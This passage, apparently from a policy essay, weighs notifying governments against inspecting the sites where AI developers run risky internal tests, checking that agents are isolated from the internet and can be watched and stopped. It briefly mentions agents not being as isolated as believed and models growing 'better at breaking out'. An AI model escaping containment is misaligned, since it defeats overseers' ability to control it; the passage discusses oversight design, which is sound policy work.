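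Notifying the government before a risky internal test would take far less time, but it would prevent little unless someone read the notice and could act on it. Inspecting the place where the tests happen might work better. Governments already license nuclear reactors and approve some high-security biology laboratories this way, without reviewing every experiment. An AI developer could show once a year that its test computers had no route to the internet and that staff could see what the agents were doing and stop them quickly. The developer would know the inspection date well in advance, and most new models wouldn't need a separate approval.

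Inspectors could still miss a flaw, as OpenAI did when it believed its agents were isolated. They would also need to return when the developer changed its systems or its models became much better at breaking out. If they found a serious flaw, they would have good reason to stop every dangerous test at that site until the developer fixed it, which could delay several launches at once.
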